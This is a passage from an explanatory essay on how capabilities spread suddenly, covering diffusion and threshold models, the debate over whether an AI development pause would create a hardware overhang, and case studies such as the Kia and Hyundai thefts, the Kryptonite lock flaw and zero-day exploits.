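Not every capability starts slowly. Lilien and colleagues note that if *p* is larger than *q*, uptake is highest at launch and then falls, as it does for blockbuster films. More copying can also delay the peak. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, an online textbook chapter, shows that a small increase in *q* has this effect when *q* is less than about 3.6 times *p*. In that range, publicity already produces rapid early uptake, and extra copying adds most to later uptake.

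The model treats all actors as interchangeable. Weak and strong actors are equally likely to join late, so the model, unlike the cost calculation, can't show who takes part in a rush. It also assumes that the number of potential users is fixed, that all of them eventually adopt, that anyone can come into contact with anyone else, and that users always make the method look attractive. But a burglar might put others off by getting caught with the new device, or might keep it secret so that others can't copy it.

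Lilien and colleagues point out two further weaknesses in the model's forecasts. First, past data come mostly from products that succeeded, so a forecast based on them will be too favourable to a new one. Someone who studies only capabilities that spread will likewise overestimate how often others will. Second, *p* and *q* are hard to estimate until several periods of uptake have passed, and by then a company has already made its main investments. Defenders face a similar problem, because they have to prepare before good estimates are available.

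An equation can fit past data well even if people don't behave as it describes. In the chapter *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, the Bass model is fitted to quarterly iPhone sales from 2007 to early 2016 and accounts for 87% of their variation. But the model describes first purchases, and many of those phones replaced older ones.

### Waiting for others to go first

Some people hold back because acting alone is dangerous or embarrassing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) with the example of a riot, in which each rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. He defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must join before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. People weigh benefits against drawbacks as in the calculation with 1,000 actors, but here each person's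 decision also changes the drawbacks for everyone else.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one person. A newspaper would probably describe a violent mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among peaceful citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

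In general, the people who act in each round are those whose thresholds are no higher than the share acting in the previous round. If *r*(*t*) is the share acting at time *t*, and *H*(*x*) is the share with thresholds of *x* or less, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *H*(*r*(*t*)). The process stops when a round adds nobody new.

A small change can have just as large an effect in a more realistic crowd. Granovetter also gave 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are close together, too few people are willing to start, and at most about six end up rioting. As the spread widens, the number of rioters changes little until the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, reaches about 12.2. The number then jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is still 25.

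Chance can have the same effect. Suppose that thresholds in a large city run evenly from 0% to 99%, and that crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of these crowds will have nobody willing to start, and another 14% will have one starter and nobody willing to follow. So slightly more than half of the crowds will produce one rioter or none, even though they all come from the same population. Two cities with identical residents could have very different histories by chance.

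This is why a rush can be hard to predict. A survey might show that most people in a group would like to use a method, but predicting a rush also requires finding the few people whose thresholds form the early links in the chain. Thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and they change with the situation, since someone who would join one riot might avoid another.

Granovetter describes David Dozier's attempt to measure thresholds using records from 23 Korean villages, which showed the month in which each woman first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier estimated how thresholds depended on women's circumstances in 18 of the villages, then predicted uptake in the other five. The predictions were far better than those of standard methods when the circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they didn't. Granovetter urges caution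 even about the successful predictions, because nobody could have measured some of the circumstances before the period began.

Secrecy is another obstacle to uptake. If people hide what they do, others may believe that hardly anyone has started, even when the true number is already above their thresholds. This matters for crime and spying, where users have good reason to stay quiet. A news report that reveals how common a method is could start a rush without explaining the method or making it cheaper. Such a report would create an attention hazard, as described in the first section.

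Granovetter's crowds are unpredictable partly because everyone follows a threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, repeated the bell-curve case with people who acted too early or held back too long about 3% of the time on average. All the simulated groups of 100 people then reached nearly full participation, usually within 25 rounds, compared with about a quarter of groups when nobody made mistakes. Someone who acts too early can fill a gap in the sequence of thresholds, and the others then follow as usual.

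Groups of 1,000 reached full participation within ten rounds, while groups of ten remained nearly as unpredictable as before. Macy and Evtushenko also found that mistakes can sometimes start a rush in groups that have too few natural starters. These results come from simulations, not real crowds, but they suggest a limit to Granovetter's result. Whether a dozen governments take up a new weapon may depend on the peculiarities of one of them. Among many thousands of criminals who can see what others are doing, someone will probably try a promising method before long, and it matters less who does.

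### Telling the causes apart

All these explanations fit a number of users that rises slowly and then quickly. Which one is correct matters to anyone who wants to prevent the next rush, because keeping a method out of the news will do little if a cheap tool caused the last one.

*Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2009), by the economist Peyton Young, shows that three processes by which people adopt an innovation each leave their own pattern in the adoption curve, even when people differ widely from one another. In contagion, people adopt after contact with users, as in Bass's model. In social influence, they adopt once enough others have, as in Granovetter's model. In social learning, they wait for enough evidence that the method works. Social learning resembles the cost calculation, except that the believed chance of success rises as people see earlier users' results. Young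 illustrates the approach with a classic study of how farmers took up hybrid corn.

The most useful clue is the percentage growth in the number of users. Under contagion with constant *p* and *q*, this percentage can only fall. In the starting case above, the number of users grows at 59% per period when 1% have adopted, 46% when 10% have, and 25% when half have. More people join each period early on, but existing users have fewer and fewer people left to recruit. Differences between people don't change this, because those who respond most readily join first, so the people left are more reluctant.

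If the number of users grows by 20% in one period, 40% in the next and 80% in the one after that, steady contagion can't explain the pattern. Social influence can, if the number of users passes many people's thresholds at about the same time. Social learning can too, because a few early users supply little evidence, but as evidence accumulates, many cautious people may become convinced within a short time. If people instead decide alone after a single piece of news, uptake should be fastest soon after the news and then slow down.

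The test assumes that outside conditions stay the same, which is a serious limitation. A price cut or a burst of publicity halfway through can make percentage growth rise under plain contagion too. Rising percentage growth therefore rules out contagion under constant conditions, but doesn't show which alternative is right. The pattern is also clearest at the beginning, when there are so few users that a few miscounts can change the percentages a lot. With crimes, publicity may change the count itself, because police who know what a method looks like will recognise more cases of it. Recorded use can then jump even if actual use hasn't.

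It can be hard to tell why a technology spread, even with good data. *Medical Innovation*, by Coleman, Katz and Menzel, treated the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors as social contagion. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, reanalysed the data on the same doctors and added data on how heavily drug companies had advertised. The apparent effect of contagion disappeared once they took the advertising into account. Some later analyses dispute that conclusion and do find an influence from doctors' social networks, so the cause is still in doubt after decades of work on one of the field's best-known datasets.

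Data on who knows whom do not settle whether people influence each other's choices, because friends tend to be alike to begin with and may make the same choice independently. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that observational data can separate this likeness from influence only under strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and then both gain weight because of their injuries.

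Connected people also share surroundings, so they may act alike without copying one another. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in a street all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Most of them are responding to the rain rather than to each other. If several members of a gang start stealing the same model of car, they may have learned from each other, or they may all have watched the same video.

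Publicity and falling cost are especially hard to separate, partly because they can have the same effect on the number of adopters. In the calculation with 1,000 actors, doubling the believed chance from 10% to 20% brings the total to 400, and so does halving the costs. The adopters are also the same in both cases, those whose original costs were below 40, so you couldn't tell which change had occurred even from a list of their names.

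The same difficulty arises in the extended Bass model in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables* (Bass, Krishnan and Jain, 1994), which multiplies the rate of adoption by a term that rises when the price falls or advertising increases. Suppose that the price falls by 10% every year and that each 1% fall speeds up adoption by 3%. Adoption then runs 30% faster every year, and the curve is identical to that of a product with a constant price whose *p* and *q* are both 30% higher. An analyst who had only the sales figures would attribute the effect of the falling price to publicity and copying.

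A method also tends to get publicity around the time it becomes cheaper or easier to use. The release of a free tool is news, and reporters are more likely to cover a method once ordinary people can use it. A much-discussed demonstration, in turn, encourages programmers to write tools. In a wave of attacks on a newly published software flaw, the announcement, the first working attack program and the press coverage may appear within days of one another.

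Better records of dates help only up to a point, because the two causes can reinforce each other. In the example where the demonstration raises the believed chance to 25%, if the news comes first, the number of adopters rises from 200 to 500, and then to 1,000 when the tool appears. The news then seems to account for 300 new adopters and the tool for 500. If the tool comes first, the number rises from 200 to 400 and then to 1,000, so the tool seems to account for 200 and the news for 600. Of the 800 new adopters, 300 adopt only when both causes are present, and there is no correct way to divide those 300 between the news and the tool.

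More convincing evidence comes from cases where one cause is present without the other. A tool might work on one version of a router but not on a similar version that received the same news coverage. The tool probably made the difference if attacks rise only on the first version, but probably didn't if they rise equally on both. Researchers can also ask users when they first heard of the method and what stopped them from trying it earlier, though those who used it for crime may not answer truthfully.

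## How common are overhangs, and does a pause create one?

A temporary ban shows how a single obstacle can create an overhang. While the ban lasts, people can't use the technology, however cheap its parts become, and when it ends, that obstacle disappears. Some opponents of a pause in AI development predict a jump in capabilities when the pause ends, because chips would have improved for years without anyone training new models on them, and companies would use the whole improvement at once. A pause intended to make AI safer would then have created an input overhang.

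### The argument against a pause

Jeffrey Heninger set out this argument for AI Impacts in December 2023, using an imaginary law that bans all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years and then ends completely. The prediction of a harmful jump needs four premises:

1. Chips keep getting better and cheaper during the ban.
2. The ban ends suddenly, or companies find a way round it.
3. Companies can quickly put the better chips to use, so their models catch up with where they would have been without a ban.
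4. Several years of progress within a few months do more harm than the same progress at the usual speed.

Without the last premise, the argument would be only a forecast of a jump, not an objection to a pause. After a jump, safety researchers would have less time to study each generation of models, and the public would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate ones. Someone who accepts all four premises might prefer to let AI development continue without a pause, so that the supply of chips keeps progress fairly smooth.

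*We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and on AI companies' safety policies, gives one of the strongest warnings that a pause could create an overhang. If a temporary ban covered large training runs but left companies free to improve their algorithms, build more hardware and refine models after training, ending it "might lead to extraordinarily fast progress, much faster than the default", and to a more intense international race. The ban might fail because companies found a way to scale up that the law didn't cover, or because people came to feel that its supporters "cried wolf". Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports restraint but lists overhangs among its possible harms, since society might not have adapted to the progress that had built up.

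### Heninger's search for precedents

Heninger checked two collections of data to see whether other technologies had jumped after a pause. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of discontinuous progress added 21 case studies, most of which track the best performance anyone had achieved by each date.

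Heninger looked for graphs with a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. A graph with that shape counted only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a regulation, had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized, and summarized the study's results as "No".

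The land speed record came closest, since war had interrupted it and jet engines then drove the recovery. But it didn't quite get back to its 1920 to 1940 trend and soon stalled again. After an earlier pause, it hadn't caught up at all.

Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators roughly followed the pattern expected from a pause, but it slowed because existing designs were nearing their limits, not because anyone had held the engineers back.

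Prohibition was a better test in one respect, because the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. American industry became much more efficient in those years, and producers abroad kept making alcohol, so legal alcohol might have returned at a much lower price. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price. This evidence is indirect, since thirteen years without legal alcohol may also have changed people's habits.

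Most of the other graphs looked even less like an overhang. Many had no clear trend, and many showed a pause followed by growth at the old rate or a slower one. Sudden leaps were uncommon, and they were more likely to follow faster growth than to follow a pause.

Naval building between the world wars is another candidate. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers largely stopped building battleships while aircraft kept improving. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, and within a decade the United States had built an enormous fleet of aircraft carriers. But it built most of them because it was at war, and would have needed many new warships even without the treaty.

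Heninger found one partial match, the land speed record, among 156 datasets, which is a rate below 1%. But technologies that were never interrupted can't show what happens after an interruption, so the rate should count only outside interruptions during which inputs kept improving. Heninger doesn't report how many of these there were. If there were only four, the rate would be one in four. The search is good evidence that this kind of jump is rare in the history of technology, but much weaker evidence about what would follow a pause in AI.

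### Why there are so few examples

One of Heninger's explanations, which he calls speculative, is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. The coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban comes up for renewal, while the banned industry has probably lost money and influence. Bans that do end often leave rules behind. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists resumed most of this work under strict guidelines after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

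The researcher Katja Grace argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that there is little risk of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so useful. Grace wants dangerous AI development to stop soon and is answering people who fear it would never restart. If Grace is right, an AI ban is more likely to end, but it could still end gradually.

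A ban might also drive away investors and skilled workers. New technologies often depend on investors who expect large profits later, and a ban gives them a reason to put their money elsewhere. Heninger expects investors to return faster than skilled workers, who may have changed careers. A pseudonymous opponent of pausing, wolajacy (2026), goes further in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, predicting that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little investment and slow progress. On this view, AI is advancing quickly because investment keeps growing, and that momentum would be hard to restore once lost. Other opponents fear that AI would leap ahead after a pause, but a single pause is unlikely to have both effects.

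Heninger's remaining explanation is that if a ban reduced AI companies' chip orders, chipmakers would have less reason to develop better chips. AI companies are among the main buyers of graphics processors, which run most models, and are the only market for Google's specialised AI chips. Record-breaking cars did not drive the development of jet engines, because they made up almost none of the market for them.

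The most important reply to the study on AI Impacts came from a reader, who argued that many technologies don't develop a hardware overhang because research into the technology itself limits them. AI may instead be limited by computing power, which "will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI". If so, AI could be an exception to the historical pattern.

The reply explains why precedents might be a poor guide, but it doesn't address the loss of demand for chips. Computing will keep getting cheaper at the same rate only if enough people still buy them. By 2026 AI companies wanted so many that Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) described a shortage. A ban on all AI would remove much of that demand, but a ban only on training new models would remove less, because companies would still need chips to run their existing models for customers.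 The narrower ban is therefore more likely to leave a large stock of better hardware, as in the scenario *We're Not Ready* warns about.

People don't usually expect an overhang in other industries. Heninger gives the example of nuclear power, which was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until regulation reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say that lighter regulation could cut building costs to a tenth of today's, roughly back to their 1960s level. They don't expect a full return to the old trend, which would make reactors about a million times cheaper.

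### What the size of a jump depends on

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, published three months before Heninger's search, Zach Stein-Perlman worked out what the disagreement depends on. Stein-Perlman measures the overhang by how much a leading company could quickly increase the computing it uses for training, if it wanted to and the law allowed it.

How far companies could catch up after a pause is uncertain. At one extreme, AI progress follows an underlying curve, and a company that has paused soon returns to it. At the other, progress resumes at its old speed, so a five-year pause leaves AI permanently five years behind. Stein-Perlman expects something in between but doesn't know where. One way to think about this is to consider how good a model as large as GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, computing power is what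 matters, and companies could catch up fast. If it would have been much worse, they would also need to make up the missing years of research.

A rough calculation shows how much could build up. Suppose, as in the example in the first section, that the price of computing halves every two years. Algorithms improve too. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. If both trends continue during a pause, the same budget will go further when it ends:

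| Length of pause | Gain from cheaper computing | Gain from better algorithms | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.01 times | 1.04 times | 1.05 times |
| 90 days | 1.09 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | 5.7 times | 181 times | 1,024 times |

Most of the large five-year figure comes from algorithms, so a lot depends on whether the pause covers research as well as training. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause reduces AI capabilities research and the computing available for experiments. A pause that stopped this research completely would leave only the gain from cheaper computing.

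Cheaper computing alone might not be enough for a company to catch up after a pause. Suppose a company had been tripling the computing in its training runs every year, mostly by spending more. Without a pause, it would have reached 243 times its original level after five years. If it paused for those five years and kept the same budget, cheaper computing would bring it to 5.7 times the original level, and it would need to multiply its budget by about 43 to close the gap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons why that would be hard to do quickly: investors who are unsure of the returns prefer to spend in stages, and larger projects take longer to go from the initial decision to a finished product.

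Companies also learn from each training run. Stein-Perlman points out that a very large run would go better if the company had completed one a tenth of the size the year before. Better models also speed up further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting investors and researchers, and helping with the research. A pause interrupts all of this, so AI is less likely to catch up fully to where it would have been without one.

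AI's help with research has become much more important since Stein-Perlman wrote. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has at least doubled the speed of progress compared with before it contributed much to research. After reading an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold already. A pause that stopped AI systems from doing research would therefore prevent more progress per month than it would have in 2023. But if companies could keep using existing models to improve their algorithms, the backlog would also grow faster.

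How a pause ends matters as much as its length. A law may expire, a court may strike it down, or a government may repeal it because it fears a rival country is getting ahead. Stein-Perlman recommends planning for the end from the start, for example by raising a limit on training gradually instead of removing it on a fixed date. Carlsmith likewise prefers ongoing restraint to a single pause. Companies would have to show at each new level of capability that the next step was safe, and the limits on computing could tighten as algorithms improved.

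Some of the overhang could also build up outside the pause. Carlsmith calculates that if the leading developer stops and algorithms keep improving at the estimated rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the computing power would catch up in a little over two years. Making up a tenfold disadvantage takes about 3.3 halvings of eight months each. The eight-month estimate has a range of five to fourteen months, so catching up could take anywhere from about seventeen months to nearly four years. With one per cent of the computing power, it would take about four and a half years at the central rate. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition of countries could probably keep dangerous systems from appearing for at least a few years.

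A jump after a pause would not necessarily make the pause a mistake. Unless companies caught up completely, AI would still reach each level later than without the pause. But people would spend less time at the levels just below the dangerous one. Stein-Perlman considers that time especially valuable, because safety researchers would then have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of the danger. Whether the pause is worthwhile overall depends on what people do with the extra years before the jump.

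### What the graphs could miss

Heninger designed the search to find input overhangs after an outside interruption, so it provides little evidence about adoption overhangs. Suppose the best burglar in a city can open a certain lock in thirty seconds, and a video then teaches a thousand others to do it in a minute. The record is still thirty seconds, so a graph of record times would stay flat even as burglaries increased. Some of the 135 database entries include production quantities, which might reveal a rush to buy a product but would not show people finding a new use for something they already owned.

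Such a graph could leave out the reason a technology spread suddenly, as the World Wide Web shows. According to Second Thoughts, the web spread quickly because many homes and workplaces already had computers, and many of those computers had modems for email or for online services such as AOL. A record of modem speeds would do little to explain why so many people suddenly went online. The case is mixed, since the equipment was already widespread but the web itself was a recent invention.

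Long delays between invention and adoption are normal, even for very useful technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay varied widely, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. The fact that a method has gone unused for ten years is therefore little reason, on its own, to expect it to spread suddenly.

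The 45-year average measures how long countries took to start using a technology, not how common overhangs are. For much of that time, a country might have been too poor to buy the technology or have had nobody who could operate it, so the technology was out of reach. The average also doesn't show whether use rose slowly or suddenly once it began.

The bias towards successes that weakens sales forecasts also distorts any count of overhangs. The technologies Comin and Hobijn studied all became important enough for people in many countries to keep statistics on them. Methods that worked but never caught on leave far fewer records, especially if their owners kept them secret. Historians know about Germany's unused nerve agents partly because the Allies captured the shells.

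For a better estimate, researchers would list the capabilities that people could have used at a chosen date and had reason to use. They would then follow all of them for a fixed number of years and count how many spread suddenly. Without such a list, history suggests only that long delays are common and that a large performance jump after an outside interruption is hard to find, which isn't enough to calculate a percentage for adoption overhangs.

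### The 2026 debate about pacing

By late 2026 much of the argument had moved from stopping AI to slowing it down. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later "in a worse position". Pacing means developing AI faster when institutions can cope and slower when they can't. Leicht compares this to flattening a curve, and warns that nobody has worked out exactly what it would involve.

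*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the assumptions in the table, a 90-day wait would let the same budget go at most 1.4 times as far, a much smaller jump than opponents of a five-year pause have in mind.

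Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, in the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), are the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the benefits of AI and the belief that companies can build it safely. He doesn't mention hardware overhang there. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. They think reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. The overhang argument is a more serious objection to their plan than to Amodei's, because a backlog would have much longer to build up and an international agreement could collapse suddenly.

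Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, thinks a slower pace would shrink overhangs. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he accepts that safety concerns motivate the call for pacing, but argues that pacing would also solve several business problems for the leading AI companies. He says their models have improved so fast that several overhangs have formed, starting with a capability overhang, and that slower improvement would give the companies time to reduce them.

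Thompson thinks Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was so useful in late 2025 because of improvements to Claude Code, the program through which people used the model, more than because of the model itself. He had argued that companies that built both the model and the program would earn most of the profits. But he has since found that he can build such a program himself, and Microsoft's chief executive has told him that Microsoft's version works with models from several companies. If customers can switch models easily, a leading AI company has good reason to want more time to develop products around the models it already has.

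In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) defends pacing from the point of view of people who want AI to advance quickly, summing up the case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts a military saying about how people who hurry lose more time to their mistakes than they save. If this is true of AI, pacing would lose little progress in the long run and leave less to catch up on afterwards.

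Thompson and the opponents of a pause can both be right, because they are describing different overhangs. When model development slows, users have time to catch up with existing models, so the capability overhang shrinks if they use that time to learn and reorganise. Judging by the cotton mills, that could take much longer than 90 days. Meanwhile, chips may improve faster than the models that use them, so the hardware overhang grows.

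A proposal from the AI Futures Project could reduce one overhang while creating another. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would limit the share of computing that AI companies spend on making their models more capable, and move the rest to customers, safety research and other uses. In its example, the share a company spends on capabilities research would fall from 64% to about 19%, while the share that serves customers would rise from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Customers could use far more AI in the meantime. But the company would keep its chips, so if the 15% cap suddenly disappeared, it could more than quadruple the computing it spent on capabilities research without buying more.

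## How quickly are known security flaws exploited once they are publicised?

Insurers' counts of stolen cars and antivirus companies' counts of attacks let researchers compare how often people used a weakness before and after it became widely known. A graph of record lock-picking times doesn't allow this comparison, because it can't show how many burglars have learned a trick.

### Kia and Hyundai cars

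An immobiliser keeps a car's engine from starting unless it recognises an electronic chip in the key. In the United States, immobilisers were standard on only 26% of Kia and Hyundai's 2015 models, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). The affected models go back to 2011, so the weakness had existed for about a decade when videos showing how to steal the cars began spreading on social media in 2021.

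The institute, a research body funded by insurers, measures theft as claims per 1,000 cars insured for a year, counting stolen parts and belongings as well as whole cars. Before 2020 the rate for Kias and Hyundais was close to the average for all makes, which was below three. The Kia and Hyundai rate began to rise in mid-2020 and peaked in mid-2023. Among the cars that qualified for a later repair, it exceeded 37 in the worst months, more than twelve times the average for all makes.

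A general rise in crime can explain only a little of what happened to Kias and Hyundais. Car theft rose during the pandemic, but the rate for all makes stayed below three in every month from 2019 to 2024. The cars' value does not explain the thefts either. IIHS's *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* (2022) describes them as bargain-priced vehicles that had come to rival muscle cars and luxury SUVs as targets. In 2021, theft claims for 2015–2019 models were already nearly twice as common for the two makes as for all others.

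The institute attributes the rise only partly to the videos, and claims were already increasing in mid-2020, so it is harder to tell how much of the rise the videos caused. The problem later spread to more states and more model years, which could be because of publicity or because thieves copied one another.

The thefts meet the three conditions for releasing an overhang. The cars were parked on ordinary streets, enough people wanted to take them, and thefts multiplied even though the cars had not changed.

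In February 2023 the two companies began offering a software update. Once the driver locks an updated car with the key fob, it starts only if a key is in the ignition. Updated cars also carry a window sticker to warn thieves. The institute compared updated cars with eligible cars without the update, allowing for differences in model, location and driver. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole car.

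They also had 50% more claims for vandalism. The institute suspects that thieves damaged the cars while breaking in, then failed to start them. If so, the update blocked the method, but many thieves still thought it would work.

Owners who bothered to get the update may also have parked more carefully, which could explain part of the 46%. But the comparison leaves out any benefit to cars without the update. Thefts of those cars also fell, especially in late 2024, perhaps because thieves had tried too many cars that wouldn't start, or because the craze had passed. By December 2024 the claim rate for eligible cars was about 70% below its peak, but at 10 or 11 per 1,000 it was still more than three times the average for all makes.

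The repair spread much more slowly than the thefts had. Almost two years after the update came out, Hyundai had installed it on 41% of eligible cars. The Hyundai Elantra and Sonata were still the two most stolen vehicles in the country in the first half of 2025, according to Auto Remarketing's *Vehicle thefts drop 23% in first half of 2025, continuing downward trend*. That ranking isn't adjusted for how many of each model are on the road.

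### The Kryptonite bicycle lock

On Sunday 12 September 2004, Chris Brennan, a cyclist in San Francisco, warned an internet forum that a cheap ballpoint pen could open an expensive Kryptonite lock. Other cyclists doubted it until some of them posted videos. Polgreen (2004) reported in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Lock* that by Thursday nearly 170,000 people had seen the warning and 125,000 had downloaded a video from one designer's website. Bicycle shops across the country took the locks off their shelves.

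Marc Weber Tobias, a security expert, told Polgreen that the flaw was already well known in security circles, and his own website had carried warnings about locks of this type. Freedom to Tinker's *Bike Lock Fiasco* (2004) concluded that the crisis began when the general public learned of the trick, not when somebody discovered it.

British cyclists had read about the flaw in bicycle locks like Kryptonite's in 1992. A consumer campaigner, Brian Wade, warned lock suppliers early that year, and two cycling magazines described the flaw in August and October. According to BikeBiz's *What does Kryptonite Corp think about blogging*, the issue then disappeared from public view. Kryptonite had changed hands since 1992, and its managers in 2004 said they had not known about the article. A British distributor recalled to BikeBiz that the price of such locks "fell overnight" after the earlier publicity.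 But cyclists elsewhere kept buying them, so the flaw became news again in 2004.

Even in 2004, the alarm varied by country. It was greatest in the United States and Canada, where Kryptonite led the market, and much weaker in Britain. In Germany, Kryptonite's distributor did not see shops clearing their shelves. People there could have watched the same videos, so access to the method can't explain the difference.

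The expected rush of thieves may never have come. Kryptonite told BikeBiz that it had seen "some increase, but not a huge leap" in customers reporting thefts by this method. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, and its figures covered only customers who made a claim. Still, thieves may have had little use for the method. A reader commenting under the Freedom to Tinker post, drawing on BikeBiz's reporting, noted that most bicycle thieves preferred to force locks open with tools such as car jacks. Someone who can already break a lock in seconds gains little from a quieter way to open it, whereas the Kia videos helped people who could not previously have stolen a car.

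The publicity had more effect on the manufacturer. Kryptonite first offered a partial upgrade with many conditions, then switched to free replacements eleven days after Brennan's post. The company estimated the total cost at about $10 million. It was already about to launch locks with a different mechanism, and it acknowledged that the forum post "made us do things quicker".

### From flaw to exploit to patch

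A vulnerability is a programming mistake, missed before the software's release, that lets an outsider do something the owner would not allow, such as run commands or read private files. An exploit is a program or procedure that takes advantage of it, and a patch is the maker's correction. A vulnerability is disclosed when somebody publishes it, usually with an entry in a public database.

A flaw can be exploited, disclosed and patched in almost any order. Criminals or spies may find it first and use it in secret. This is called a zero-day attack, because the maker has had no days to prepare. Or a researcher may find the flaw and tell the maker, who announces it and publishes a patch at the same time. The danger continues after disclosure, since every owner still has to install the patch. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) describes the period after disclosure as a race between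 attackers and defenders that can last for years.

The patch may itself help attackers, because it shows them which part of the program was faulty. To work out how these effects combine, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, use a model close to the cost calculation with 1,000 actors. Suppose there are *N* attackers, a share *m* of them know about the flaw, and each can launch *κ* attacks. If a share *n* of computers have the flaw, and the owners of a share *θ* of those have installed the patch, an attack on a random computer succeeds with probability *n*(1 − *θ*). Let *F* be the share of attackers whose expected gain exceeds the cost of attacking, including the cost of getting an exploit. Then

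number of attacks = *N* × *m* × *κ* × *F*

Publication raises *m*, the share of attackers who know about the flaw. If *m* rises from 1% to 50%, attacks increase fiftyfold even though nobody's costs have changed. A patch gradually raises *θ*, which lowers the expected gain and therefore *F*. But *m* rises at first if the patch also tells attackers about the flaw, and *F* rises at first if it makes an exploit cheaper to write. The model can't show which effect is larger, so Arora and colleagues turned to measurement.

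### Attacks before and after disclosure

Zero-day attacks are hard to study because nobody knows to look for them at the time. Bilge and Dumitras studied them in retrospect, using data from the antivirus company Symantec, whose customers had agreed to let it record the program files downloaded on 11 million computers. They identified malicious files that exploited flaws already made public, then searched the records for the date each file first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, somebody had been using the flaw in secret.

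A study of 11 million computers found 18 security flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed, which is known as a zero-day attack. The flaws were disclosed between 2008 and 2011, and nobody had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks went on for about ten months on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted two and a half years. Attackers used 15 of the flaws against fewer than 1,000 computers each. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files by a factor of between 183 and 85,000.

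The method missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts already knew about, including many that attackers exploited through websites or documents instead of program files. It also used different measures before and after disclosure. For the period before, Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of files that Symantec later recognised as malicious. For the period after, they counted the times its antivirus software detected an attack. The earlier count would miss any malicious file that vanished before anyone identified it, which makes the increase look larger. This could easily account for a doubling, but is much less likely to account for an increase by a factor of thousands.

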